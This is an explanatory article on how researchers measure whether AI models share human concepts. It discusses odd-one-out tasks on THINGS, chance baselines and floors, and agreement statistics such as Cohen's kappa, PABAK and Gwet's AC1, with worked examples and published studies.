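# Measuring agreement between model representations and human concepts, with correction for chance

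## What is compared when a model is said to share human concepts

To test whether an AI model shares human concepts, researchers show the same items to the model and to people, record how each labels, sorts or compares them, and compute a score for how well the two records match. They treat a high score as evidence that the model organises the world much as people do. But a model and a person can match on many items for reasons that have little to do with concepts, such as both being accurate or both favouring the same answer. The score therefore needs a correction for chance, and researchers disagree about what chance means here.

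Such claims reach a wide public. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million similarity judgements from models that answer questions in words. They concluded that the models' object representations resemble human ones in fundamental ways but are not identical to them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped most of that caution in *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), announcing that scientists had "confirmed" that the models can develop human-like concepts.

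### Representations and concepts

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it passes through successive layers. The pattern of activations for an input is the model's representation of that input. A single activation usually means nothing to a human reader, but comparing the lists for different inputs is more useful. If the lists for a cat and a dog resemble each other more than either resembles the list for a candelabra, then the model represents cats and dogs as closer to each other than to candelabras.

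Anyone with access to a model's internals can read these lists directly, which isn't possible with a person. As Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, cognitive scientists typically treat people as black boxes and infer their internal representations from behaviour. A "human concept" in this literature is therefore whatever researchers infer from people's labels, categories or similarity judgements. This measurement could change with a different task or group of people.

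Researchers are in much the same position with commercial models, since the companies that sell them seldom release activations. Du and colleagues inferred their models' representations from the models' choices, as a psychologist would. They also used 48 objects and two open models to check whether this method gives the same results as using activations. For Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text, they built one table of object similarities from its answers and another from its activations. The two tables correlated at only 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. The table from the answers correlated with the human table at 0.70, and the table from the activations at 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations with the human table were 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations, so the choice of method made little difference. Researchers who report that Qwen2-VL resembles people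 therefore need to say whether they mean its answers or its activations.

### The kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence that a model shares human concepts is that it gives the same answers as people. For example, a person and a model may both choose "bear" from a list of sixteen words for a black silhouette, or pick the same one of three objects as least like the others. If their answers differ, then their representations differ, or the steps from representation to answer differ, or both. A match shows less, because different inner workings can produce the same output. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting programs that return the same list by different steps. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) apply the same reasoning to mistakes. They argue that two observers who share a strategy must make similar errors,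 but that similar errors do not prove a shared strategy. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models against published human data. They accordingly make claims only about whether behaviour agrees, not about mechanism.

Researchers can also compare how models and humans group items. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They ran a clustering algorithm on the representations of more than forty language models and scored the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models reached about 0.55 at their best layers, well above chance, but two details limit what this shows about whether models think like humans. The researchers set the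 number of groups to match the human categories, so the result does not show whether the models' representations would fall into that many groups otherwise. And Word2Vec and GloVe, much older and simpler methods that derive word representations from which words occur near each other, scored about as well as the large models.

A model can also sort items into the same categories as people without capturing how typical people consider each item to be. For example, people regard an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a poor example of one. Shani and colleagues compared such typicality ratings with the models' representations and found correlations below 0.2 for most models.

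A fuller comparison uses the whole similarity structure, which contains far more information than a list of right answers. Researchers tabulate how different each pair of items is for people, do the same for the model, and correlate the two tables. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) applies a version of this method to 77 language models. It collects 35,000 three-item similarity judgements from each model, turns each set of judgements into a map of concepts, and compares the maps with a human one. Such a comparison can still mislead, because a few coarse distinctions may account for most of the correlation. Two systems that both separate animals from tools, but otherwise have little in common, will correlate on any set of items that is half animals and half tools.

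The remaining kind of evidence concerns single internal features. A researcher finds one component of a model's activations that becomes active for, say, legal terminology, and names it after that concept. Much of this work relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. A well-named feature would be the most direct sign of a concept inside a model, but a fitting name alone is weak evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values, and the resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Even if a feature does match a concept, the model may not use it the way people use the concept.

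### The odd-one-out task

Much of the research on similarity uses one task, called the odd-one-out task, and one collection of data. In the task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice implies that the person considers the remaining two more similar to each other than either is to the one picked. Psychologists like the task because it needs no rating scale, on which one person might give a 6 out of 10 and another an 8 for the same degree of similarity. The third object also provides context for the comparison. A person would pair a cat with a dog if the third object were a candelabra, but might pair the dog with a wolf if the third object were a wolf.

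The data come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects chosen to represent the nameable objects of American English. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out judgements, collected online from 12,340 people. This is a large number for psychology, but the judgements cover only about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion triplets that the 1,854 objects can form.

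To fill in the rest, Hebart and colleagues fitted a list of 66 numbers to each object, so that objects people tend to keep together have similar lists. Many of the 66 dimensions have a readable meaning, such as "colorful" or "animal-related". When researchers compare a model with "human mental representations", they are often comparing it with this table of fitted numbers. The table predicts about 64% of choices not used in the fitting. Because it pools choices from thousands of people, it may not describe any one of them.

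Reading an odd-one-out choice off a model takes three steps. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, take the model's representations of the three images and compute the cosine similarity of each pair,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. They then find the most similar pair. The item outside that pair is the model's odd one out. To invent some numbers: if cat and dog score 0.71, cat and candelabra 0.22, and dog and candelabra 0.18, the model's choice is the candelabra. The share of triplets on which this choice matches the human one is the model's odd-one-out accuracy. Researchers still use the rule, for example in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). With a model that takes instructions,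 they can skip the activations and simply ask it which object is the odd one out.

The rule always returns an answer, even when the three similarities are nearly equal, such as 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30. The task forces people to choose too. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues contrast cat, dog and candelabra, which has an obvious answer, with knife, table and candelabra, which does not. One mismatch between a model and a person on the second triplet means very little, and only the mismatch rate over many triplets is worth interpreting.

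### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the human answer, with no correction for chance. Suppose two observers sort pictures into cats and dogs. Each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, so knowing which pictures one gets wrong doesn't help predict which the other gets wrong. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures. Both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, and they agree on these too because there are only two possible answers. In total, they agree on 90.5% of the pictures.

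Geirhos and colleagues count two observers as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, they give the agreement expected by chance as p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This is about 60% for two observers who are each right 72% of the time, and 98% for two who are each right 99% of the time. More accurate models will therefore seem to agree more with people even if the pattern of their mistakes is no more human.

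If a model and a person agree on 92% of such pictures when chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, they exceed chance by only 1.5 of the 9.5 percentage points available. Kappa, a statistic from 1960 used throughout this literature, is the first of these numbers divided by the second.

An obvious objection is that subtracting the 90.5% removes shared knowledge from the score along with any luck. The two observers are unrelated only in their mistakes, and both can tell cats from dogs, which is surely part of having the concepts. Whether the subtraction is right depends on the claim being tested. Accuracy is itself evidence that "the model knows what a cat is", but it is mostly a confounder when the claim is that "the model sees cats as people do".

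### Baseline, floor and ceiling

A score is easier to interpret alongside three reference points. The chance baseline is the score expected if the model and the people were unrelated, under a stated definition of "unrelated". The guessing floor is the best score possible without using the content of the items. The human ceiling is the score people get when compared with other people on the same items.

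In the odd-one-out task, random guessing scores one third on average, but always giving the same answer can score higher. In Athreya and Malladi's sample of 500 THINGS triplets, the human choice happened to be in the first position 39% of the time, so a program that always answers "1" scores 0.39. One small model they tested, SmolVLM-256M, scored 0.382, which is above the 0.333 expected from random guessing but below that program's score.

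The ceiling, or highest achievable accuracy, is well below 100% because people disagree. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues estimate it at 67.22% for individual THINGS judgements, based on 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) estimate 67.8% from 30 people's answers to 1,000 triplets, by comparing each person's answer with the majority of the others. A model that matches 50% of individual human choices is thus about halfway from random guessing to the ceiling. If guessing scored 39% on the test, the same model would be only two fifths of the way.

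Every score is estimated from a limited set of items, so each needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how far the score might move with a different sample. The usual method is the bootstrap. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) draw items at random from the test, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the original size. They recompute the score on that set, repeat the process many times, and keep the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The ranges are often wide. For raw agreement, Athreya and Malladi calculate a margin of up to 11 percentage points either way with 80 items and 4.4 points with 500. Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to two well-known benchmarks that compare the mistakes of vision models and people. The general gap between humans and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between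 models did not.

The hardest point to fix is the chance baseline, because "unrelated" has at least four meanings in use:

- The guessing rate is the score of someone who picks at random among the options, such as the 33.3% that Du and colleagues report for three objects.
- A baseline from the raters' own answer rates is the agreement to expect if each party kept its habits (how often it gives each answer, or how often it is right) but the two sets of answers fell on the items independently.
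- A baseline from shuffled items is the score that remains after a random re-pairing of the model's items with the other party's, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use to compare representations.
- An untrained-model baseline is the score of a network with random internal settings, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found to be close to a trained network's score in many of their tests of single features.

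How chance is defined can determine the conclusion. In the cats and dogs example, chance agreement is 50% if it is defined by guessing and 90.5% if it is calculated from the two observers' accuracies. An agreement of 92% is 84% of the way from chance to perfect agreement under the first definition and 16% of the way under the second.

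## The case for raw agreement on a well-designed test

The simplest way to avoid arguing over the chance baseline is to report raw agreement on a test whose chance rate is clear in advance. Readers need no statistics to understand that a model picked the same object as people on half of the triplets. Anyone with the answers can recompute the figure, and it doesn't depend on a theory of how people or models guess. On this view, researchers should put their effort into designing the test and report the chance rate next to the score.

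### A chance rate set by the design

Suppose a test offers k options, and the researchers put the human answer in each position equally often. A model that ignores the content picks position j with some probability qⱼ, so it matches the human answer that often when the answer is in position j. Its expected score over the whole test is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / k = 1/k,

because the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a model that picks the first of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time will score 70% on a quarter of the items and 10% on the rest, which averages 25%.

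*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies this reasoning to legal multiple-choice questions. The test gives models the options without the question and puts the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Nova Pro, a language model from Amazon, chose some positions more often than others, but its average accuracy was 0.271, too close to the 0.25 expected by chance to count as a difference.

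Experimental evidence also favours raw agreement. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers knew the right answers, and they made most of the bars so short that people would guess only between the two longest. Two people who guess between two bars agree on the wrong one as often as on the right one. The researchers therefore doubled the wrong agreements to get the true chance agreement, then subtracted this from raw agreement to get the true reliability. Over 384 sets of 100 paired judgements, raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, while kappa explained only 31%.

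Raw agreement was still too high, averaging 68.5% against a true 55.5%, because it included lucky matches. It also did well partly because the researchers calculated true reliability from it. The experiment compared people with people, who probably guess more alike than a person and a model do. The experiment supports using raw agreement to rank tests or raters, but not treating the number as the amount of real agreement.

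### Rescaling from a fixed rate

A known chance rate allows a simple correction. If s is the raw agreement and c the chance rate, then

(s − c) / (1 − c)

is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. The formula has the same form as kappa, but c comes from the number of options instead of the answers that people and models gave.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use this rescaling to compare twelve tests of whether a language model agrees with itself. In one test, the model writes an example of a concept and then judges whether the text is a valid example. They set c at 1/2 for the ten yes/no tests, 1/4 for the four-option test, and 1/5 for the five-option test. Raw agreement of 60% then becomes 0.20 on a yes/no test and 0.50 on the five-option test.

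The rescaling is useful when tests have different numbers of options. It adds little when comparing two models on one test, because it leaves their order unchanged, so a researcher can print the chance rate beside the raw scores instead. In both cases, the right answer has to be equally common in every position and under every label, and the options must not reveal it. Mancoridis and Hitzig's yes/no tests don't meet the first condition, because the consistent answer is always "yes" and a model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score. They list the tendency to say yes among their study's limitations.

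Another condition is that people find all the options plausible. Zhao and colleagues tested the same formula, which statisticians call S, and found that it missed the true reliability by 0.096 on average. Its average of 0.556 was almost identical to the true average of 0.555, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. As the number of bars to choose from rose from two to eight, S rose from 0.40 to 0.64, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. S rose too much because the formula lowered the chance rate from 1/2 to 1/8, although people were still guessing between the same two bars.

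The formula for S also uses the same rate of chance agreement for easy and hard comparisons. The true rate was 2% on the easiest comparisons and 38% on the hardest, since people rarely guess when they can see the answer.

### When the floor is higher than it looks

Researchers can easily check which answer options are correct across a test, but mistakes still happen. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the interface always showed the correct answer as option 1 for questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Anyone who always clicked option 1 would have scored 100% on these questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. People chose option 1 on 38.2% of them, compared with 20.9% on other tests with shuffled options. Some people may have known the answers and others may have noticed the pattern, but we can't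 tell these explanations apart from the selection rates alone. The effect on the study's overall results was small, because only 88 of its 952 items came from GPQA Diamond.

Shuffling the objects helps, but it balances the positions only on average, so the floor in Athreya and Malladi's THINGS test is 0.39 rather than 1/3. None of the seven open models that answered in words scored above 0.39. SmolVLM-256M and LLaVA-1.6-7B came close, the latter with 0.386, and the other five scored between 0.317 and 0.336. Athreya and Malladi report that several of the small models gave the same position nearly every time. Two of the 23 commercial models also scored below 0.39.

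Researchers could bring the floor back to exactly 1/3 by showing each triplet three times, with every object taking each position once. This would also expose position guessing. As *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) explains, a model that answers by content keeps choosing the same option as their order rotates, whereas a model that always answers "A" chooses a different one each time.

The right floor can also differ between models on the same test. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, agreed with people on 0.498 of the triplets. Its rescaled score is (0.498 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.25 with a random-guessing floor and (0.498 − 0.39) / 0.61 = 0.18 with a position-guessing floor. The random-guessing floor is probably more appropriate for CLIP because it processes each picture separately and receives no numbered positions. Athreya and Malladi also compare models of this type with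 random guessing.

GPT-5, by contrast, answered from a numbered picture, so 0.39 is the cautious floor for it. Its raw score of 0.531 is higher than CLIP's, but it rescales to 0.23, slightly below CLIP's 0.25. The raw gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point margin of error on either score, so neither the raw nor the rescaled ranking is secure. But the example shows that researchers have to choose a floor even when they want to avoid statistical corrections.

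Rotating the options doesn't remove clues in their wording. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, some models could often pick the right legal answer without seeing the question, and the model that did this best had almost no position preference. Researchers have to run such a test with the question or picture missing to find the score a model can get without it.

### How the choice of items changes the score

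Even with the correct chance floor, raw agreement depends heavily on which items are in the test. Suppose 80% of the pictures in a two-option test are so clear that every person and every model gets them right. On the remaining 20%, one model matches people half the time, which is the chance rate. Its raw agreement is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90, which rescales to 0.80. If only 20% of the pictures were that clear, the same model's raw agreement would be 0.60, which rescales to 0.20.

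Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) argue in *Controversial stimuli* that accurate models mostly agree with each other and with people on ordinary test images, whatever the models base their answers on. They imagine a model that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On similar photographs, its answers would look very human, although people don't sort animals this way.

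A dispute over adversarial images shows that the wrong options in a test matter as much as the pictures. Adversarial images are designed to fool a classifier, and many look like nonsense to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could anticipate the labels classifiers gave such images. In one experiment with 48 images and 48 possible labels, about 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance.

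Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this figure is a percentage of participants, not of answers. A participant who matched the classifier on only two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the classifier on about 10% of the images, compared with a chance rate of 2.1%.

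Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the images and gave new participants four labels for each, so that chance was 25%. When the researchers drew the three wrong labels at random, participants chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. For an image with a glowing orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, for example, the other labels were lighter, missile and table lamp. The two conditions had the same images, classifier answers and nominal chance rate, but the rescaled score fell from 0.33 to 0.05. Participants had apparently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, which they could do without recognising the object the classifier named.

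### Images built to divide two models

Researchers can also select items on which agreement is as difficult as possible. Golan and colleagues introduced controversial stimuli, which are images that two models confidently label in different ways. A person who chooses one of the two labels can't agree with both models, so every such image counts against at least one of them. In its simplest form, the score for how controversial an image is equals

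min { p_A(first label), p_B(second label) },

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that models A and B give to their respective labels. The score is high only if both models are confident.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used this method on four "robust" image classifiers, which are trained to keep their answers when someone makes tiny changes to an image. Earlier studies had found that such training makes models more like human vision in some respects, and the researchers wanted to know whether it also gives them human category boundaries.

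Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, a program that generates pictures, to make pictures that two classifiers would confidently classify differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. A search program found these pictures by repeatedly adjusting BigGAN's input, which kept them closer to natural pictures than adjusting individual pixels would have. The four classifiers form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign a different category to each classifier in a pair from the eight available. The researchers kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination, which gave 1,008 images.

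Sixty people each judged 168 of these images, so that ten people saw each one. They chose between the two labels that the classifiers disagreed on, shown in random left-right order, so chance was 50%. On the images built against it, each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. People were not simply guessing, since the majority vote of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. On a second measure, which also took account of confidence, two of the four classifiers showed a weak match with people.

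The scores near 50% are less informative than they look, because the design partly fixes them. The two classifiers compared on each image chose opposite labels, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. The four scores therefore had to average about 50%, however human-like the classifiers were as a group. One classifier could still have done much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images designed to divide it from another. The real scores show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but not how often the classifiers would differ from people on images not designed to divide them.

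### Whether such images are a fair test

Controversial images are unrepresentative of what people and models usually see. A search for failures in a particular model will tend to find them, and a search for failures in a particular person's vision might too. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because experimenters have no easy way to build images that target one person's vision.

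Reznik and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by testing 17 other robust classifiers on the same images. None of the 17 had been used to make or select the images, and they excluded close relatives of the original four. This comparison is fairer because the images weren't aimed at either the 17 models or the people. The models agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices on average, and the best model reached 73.2%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. The 14-point gap is larger than it sounds because chance agreement is 50%. The models were 17.3 points above chance and people were 31.3 points above it, so the models got only a little over halfway from chance to the human level.

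The 67.3% is still not an estimate of agreement on everyday pictures, because every image had divided two robust classifiers. The 17 held-out models had similar training, so many of the same images were probably difficult for them too. Reznik and colleagues didn't compare the models with people on ordinary photographs, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the selection of images. Their results are good evidence that robust classifiers and people have different category boundaries, but only weak evidence about how often this matters in normal use.

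Golan and colleagues, who devised the method, also regard natural images as a necessary benchmark. In one experiment, they compared seven classifiers with 60 people on small pictures from ten categories. Each round included 420 controversial pictures and 60 ordinary ones. JEM-20 predicted people's judgements best over the whole set, but a version of VGG-16 that came fourth overall did best on the ordinary pictures alone. A different mix of pictures could therefore have produced a different winner.

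## Correcting for how often each answer or group occurs

A fixed chance rate works only on a balanced test, and researchers sometimes have to use pictures or texts in whatever proportions they occur. If people label 80% of the pictures "animal", a program that always answers "animal" matches them on 80%. Subtracting a fixed chance rate of 50% leaves 30 percentage points that look like real agreement.

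The alternative is to calculate chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. Two raters who both say "animal" most of the time will often agree by chance, so only agreement above that level counts as evidence that they share anything.

### How Cohen's kappa works

The psychologist Jacob Cohen designed kappa to make this correction. In an invented example, a model and a group of people label 400 images as "animal" or "not animal", and the people's label for each image is their majority vote.

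| | People: animal | People: not animal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: animal | 286 | 54 | 340 |
| Model: not animal | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The two agree on 286 + 26 = 312 images, so raw agreement is 0.78. The model says "animal" at a rate of 0.85 and people at a rate of 0.80. If their answers were independent, they would both say "animal" on 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the images and both say "not animal" on 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%. That makes 71%, or 284 images. They agreed on 28 more than this, out of the 116 by which they could have exceeded it, and 28/116 is 0.24. In general,

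κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

where pₒ is the raw agreement, pₑ the expected agreement, and p₁ and p₂ the rates at which the two raters say "animal". With more than two possible answers, pₑ is the sum of the products of the two raters' rates for each answer.

A kappa of 0.24 means that the model's answers are weakly related to people's. In the table, the model's answer is "not animal" for 33% of the images that people labeled "not animal" and for 11% of the images that people labeled "animal". With 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.13 to 0.36.

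### Other ways to define expected agreement

Kappa uses a separate answer rate for each rater. Scott's pi assumes that both raters share one rate and estimates it by averaging the two. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives both formulas. If q is the average rate, pi's expected agreement is q² + (1 − q)². For the 400 images, q is 0.825 and the expected agreement is 0.711, so pi is also 0.24.

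Kappa and pi differ when the model and people give each answer at different rates. Suppose all 88 disagreements went the same way, with the model saying "animal" and people saying "not animal". Raw agreement would still be 0.78 and pi would still be 0.24, but kappa would rise to 0.30. Kappa rises because a model whose answer rates differ from people's would match them less often by chance, so more of the agreement counts as beyond chance. This is awkward if the aim is to measure how human-like a model is, since overusing an answer is itself a difference from people.

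Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements and Dₑ is the share to expect from pairing answers at random out of a common pool. The 400 images produce a pool of 800 answers, of which 660 are "animal" and 140 "not animal". Two answers drawn from this pool differ with probability

2 × 660 × 140 / (800 × 799) = 0.289,

so alpha is 1 − 0.22/0.289 = 0.24. It differs from pi only in the third decimal place here. The attraction of alpha is that it also works with missing answers, with more than two raters, and on scales where some disagreements are worse than others.

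PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, removes the effect of the answer rates. It replaces the two agreement counts with their average and does the same for the two disagreement counts, then computes kappa on the new table. Here the agreement counts of 286 and 26 both become 156, and the disagreement counts of 54 and 34 both become 44. Each rater now answers "animal" half the time, so the expected agreement is 0.50 and PABAK is 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56. With two options, PABAK always equals raw agreement corrected for a chance rate of one half.

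The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 on the theory that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. With two options, a guess matches the other answer half the time. Gwet estimates how often guessing happens as 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. For the 400 images this comes to 0.578, and half of it, 0.289, is the expected agreement. AC1 is then (0.78 − 0.289) / (1 − 0.289) = 0.69. For K possible answers with average rates q₁ to q_K, the expected agreement is

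pₑ = [q₁(1 − q₁) + … + q_K(1 − q_K)] / (K − 1).

The measures can be compared on the model and on a program that says "animal" to all 400 images without looking at them:

| Measure | Expected agreement for the model | Score of the model | Score of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none subtracted | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Scott's pi | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
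| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The program scores higher than the model on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1, although the model can distinguish some non-animals from animals and the program can't. The program's kappa is exactly 0. Its pi and alpha are below 0 because it also answers "animal" more often than people do.

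Researchers often translate these numbers into words with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". On this scale, the model's agreement with people is fair by kappa, moderate by PABAK and substantial by AC1. The program that never uses an image also reaches "substantial" by AC1. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1.

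### The kappa paradox

The model and people agree on 78% of the images in both the original table and the averaged table behind PABAK, but kappa is 0.24 in the original and 0.56 in the averaged table. When one answer dominates, kappa can be low although raw agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. The problem is familiar in medicine, where most patients don't have the disease in question.

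Critics regard this as a defect, because kappa changes with the mix of items even if the raters stay the same. Suppose two raters each label 90% of animal images and 90% of other images correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 82% of the images whatever the mix, but kappa is 0.64 if half the images show animals and 0.25 if 95% do.

The critics trace the problem to the formula for expected agreement. When 95% of the images show animals, each of these raters says "animal" 86% of the time, so the formula gives an expected chance agreement of 76%. But the raters looked at every image and were mostly right, so little of their agreement was luck. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes this explanation to Gwet and notes that the expected agreement in AC1 can never exceed 0.5. Gwet's handbook chapter, *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant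 alternative".

Some experimental evidence supports the critics. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with bars, kappa tracked true reliability much less closely than raw agreement did. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, compared the two measures on personality disorder diagnoses of 67 patients. They concluded that AC1 was more stable and less affected by how common a diagnosis was. However, Gwet was one of the researchers, and a more stable measure isn't necessarily more accurate. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, suspects that kappa is popular partly because statistical software lacks alternatives.

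Defenders of kappa reply that the low value is correct. When half the images show animals and one of the two 90%-accurate raters says "not animal", the other agrees 82% of the time. When 95% show animals, the other agrees only 36% of the time. Most of the raters' agreement is then on images of animals, which anyone could label correctly by always answering "animal". Kappa is low because, beyond their shared tendency to say "animal", one rater's answers are a poor guide to the other's.

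The defenders can also question Gwet's estimate of guessing. AC1 assumes that raters seldom guess when their answers are lopsided, but a rater who ignores the items and repeats one answer also produces lopsided answers. Two programs that always answer "animal" score 1 on both AC1 and PABAK. Kappa is undefined for them, because the expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined result seems better, since the answers give no evidence about whether the programs distinguish animals from anything else.

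In their literature review, *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, Eicher and da Silva (2026) compared their decisions to keep or drop 51 papers. They agreed on 36, which gave a PABAK of 0.41 and a kappa of 0.11. The kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 34 papers by chance, given how often each of them kept or dropped papers. The PABAK suggests moderate agreement, but knowing one researcher's decision on a paper helped very little in predicting the other's.

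Whether raw agreement or kappa is the better measure depends on the claim. If a laboratory wants to know how often two labellers will give the same answer on a similar set of images, raw agreement measures that directly. A claim about shared concepts needs evidence that the model separates animals from other things in the same way people do. The 80 images that people call "not animal" are essential to that evidence, and the model matched people on only 26 of them. The kappa of 0.24 is therefore a fair summary of the test for this purpose.

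The critics are still right that kappa depends on both the raters and the items. A model with a kappa of 0.25 on a lopsided set may be as good as one with 0.64 on a balanced set, so comparing kappas between datasets is risky. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the full table or by reporting agreement separately for each answer. For "animal", this is twice the number of images on which both raters said "animal", divided by the total number of times they said it, or 2 × 286 / (340 + 320) = 0.87. For "not animal", it is 2 × 26 / (60 + 80) = 0.37. The program that always says "animal" scores 0.89 for "animal" and 0 for "not animal", so its failure is easy to see.

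### A real case with one dominant label

The same pattern appears in *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can track what the characters in a story believe. It contains 22,343 statements of fact and belief from 895 short stories, each labeled in seven ways. The Context label marks whether a belief is deceptive, temporal (remembered or out of date), counterfactual or neutral, and about 92% of these labels are neutral. The Knowledge Access label marks whether a belief is private, shared by some characters or public, and these labels are spread more evenly.

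Before labelling the main set, the researchers had three people label about 390 statements from 21 other stories. They measured agreement among the three with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Scott's pi to three or more raters. They then compared the final human labels with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

| | Context | Knowledge Access |
|---|---|---|
| All three people gave the same label | 94.6% | 85.9% |
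| Fleiss's kappa for the three people | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Claude gave the human label | 97.2% | 89.2% |
| Cohen's kappa for Claude and the human labels | 0.77 | 0.80 |

People agreed more often on Context than on Knowledge Access, but their kappa was lower for Context. Claude's results follow the same pattern, though its two kappas are too close to rank given their margins of error. The pattern arises because the agreement expected by chance was higher for Context (about 88%, working back from Claude's figures) than for Knowledge Access (about 46%).

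An expected agreement of 88% implies that both Claude and the people chose "neutral" about 93% of the time, which leaves roughly 25 statements with any other label. Claude disagreed with the human labels on only about 11 of the 390 statements, but that is a lot compared with the 25 or so that test whether Claude can recognise a special context. Having so few of these statements also makes kappa imprecise, and Bawatneh and colleagues give a margin of ±0.13 for both Context kappas.

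The researchers then used Claude to label all 895 stories and tested ten other models against those labels. The scores measure agreement with Claude, not directly with people, but they still show that raw agreement can be misleading. On Context, a baseline that always answers "neutral" scored 91.5%. The best model, Mistral Large, scored 93.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.1%, below the baseline.

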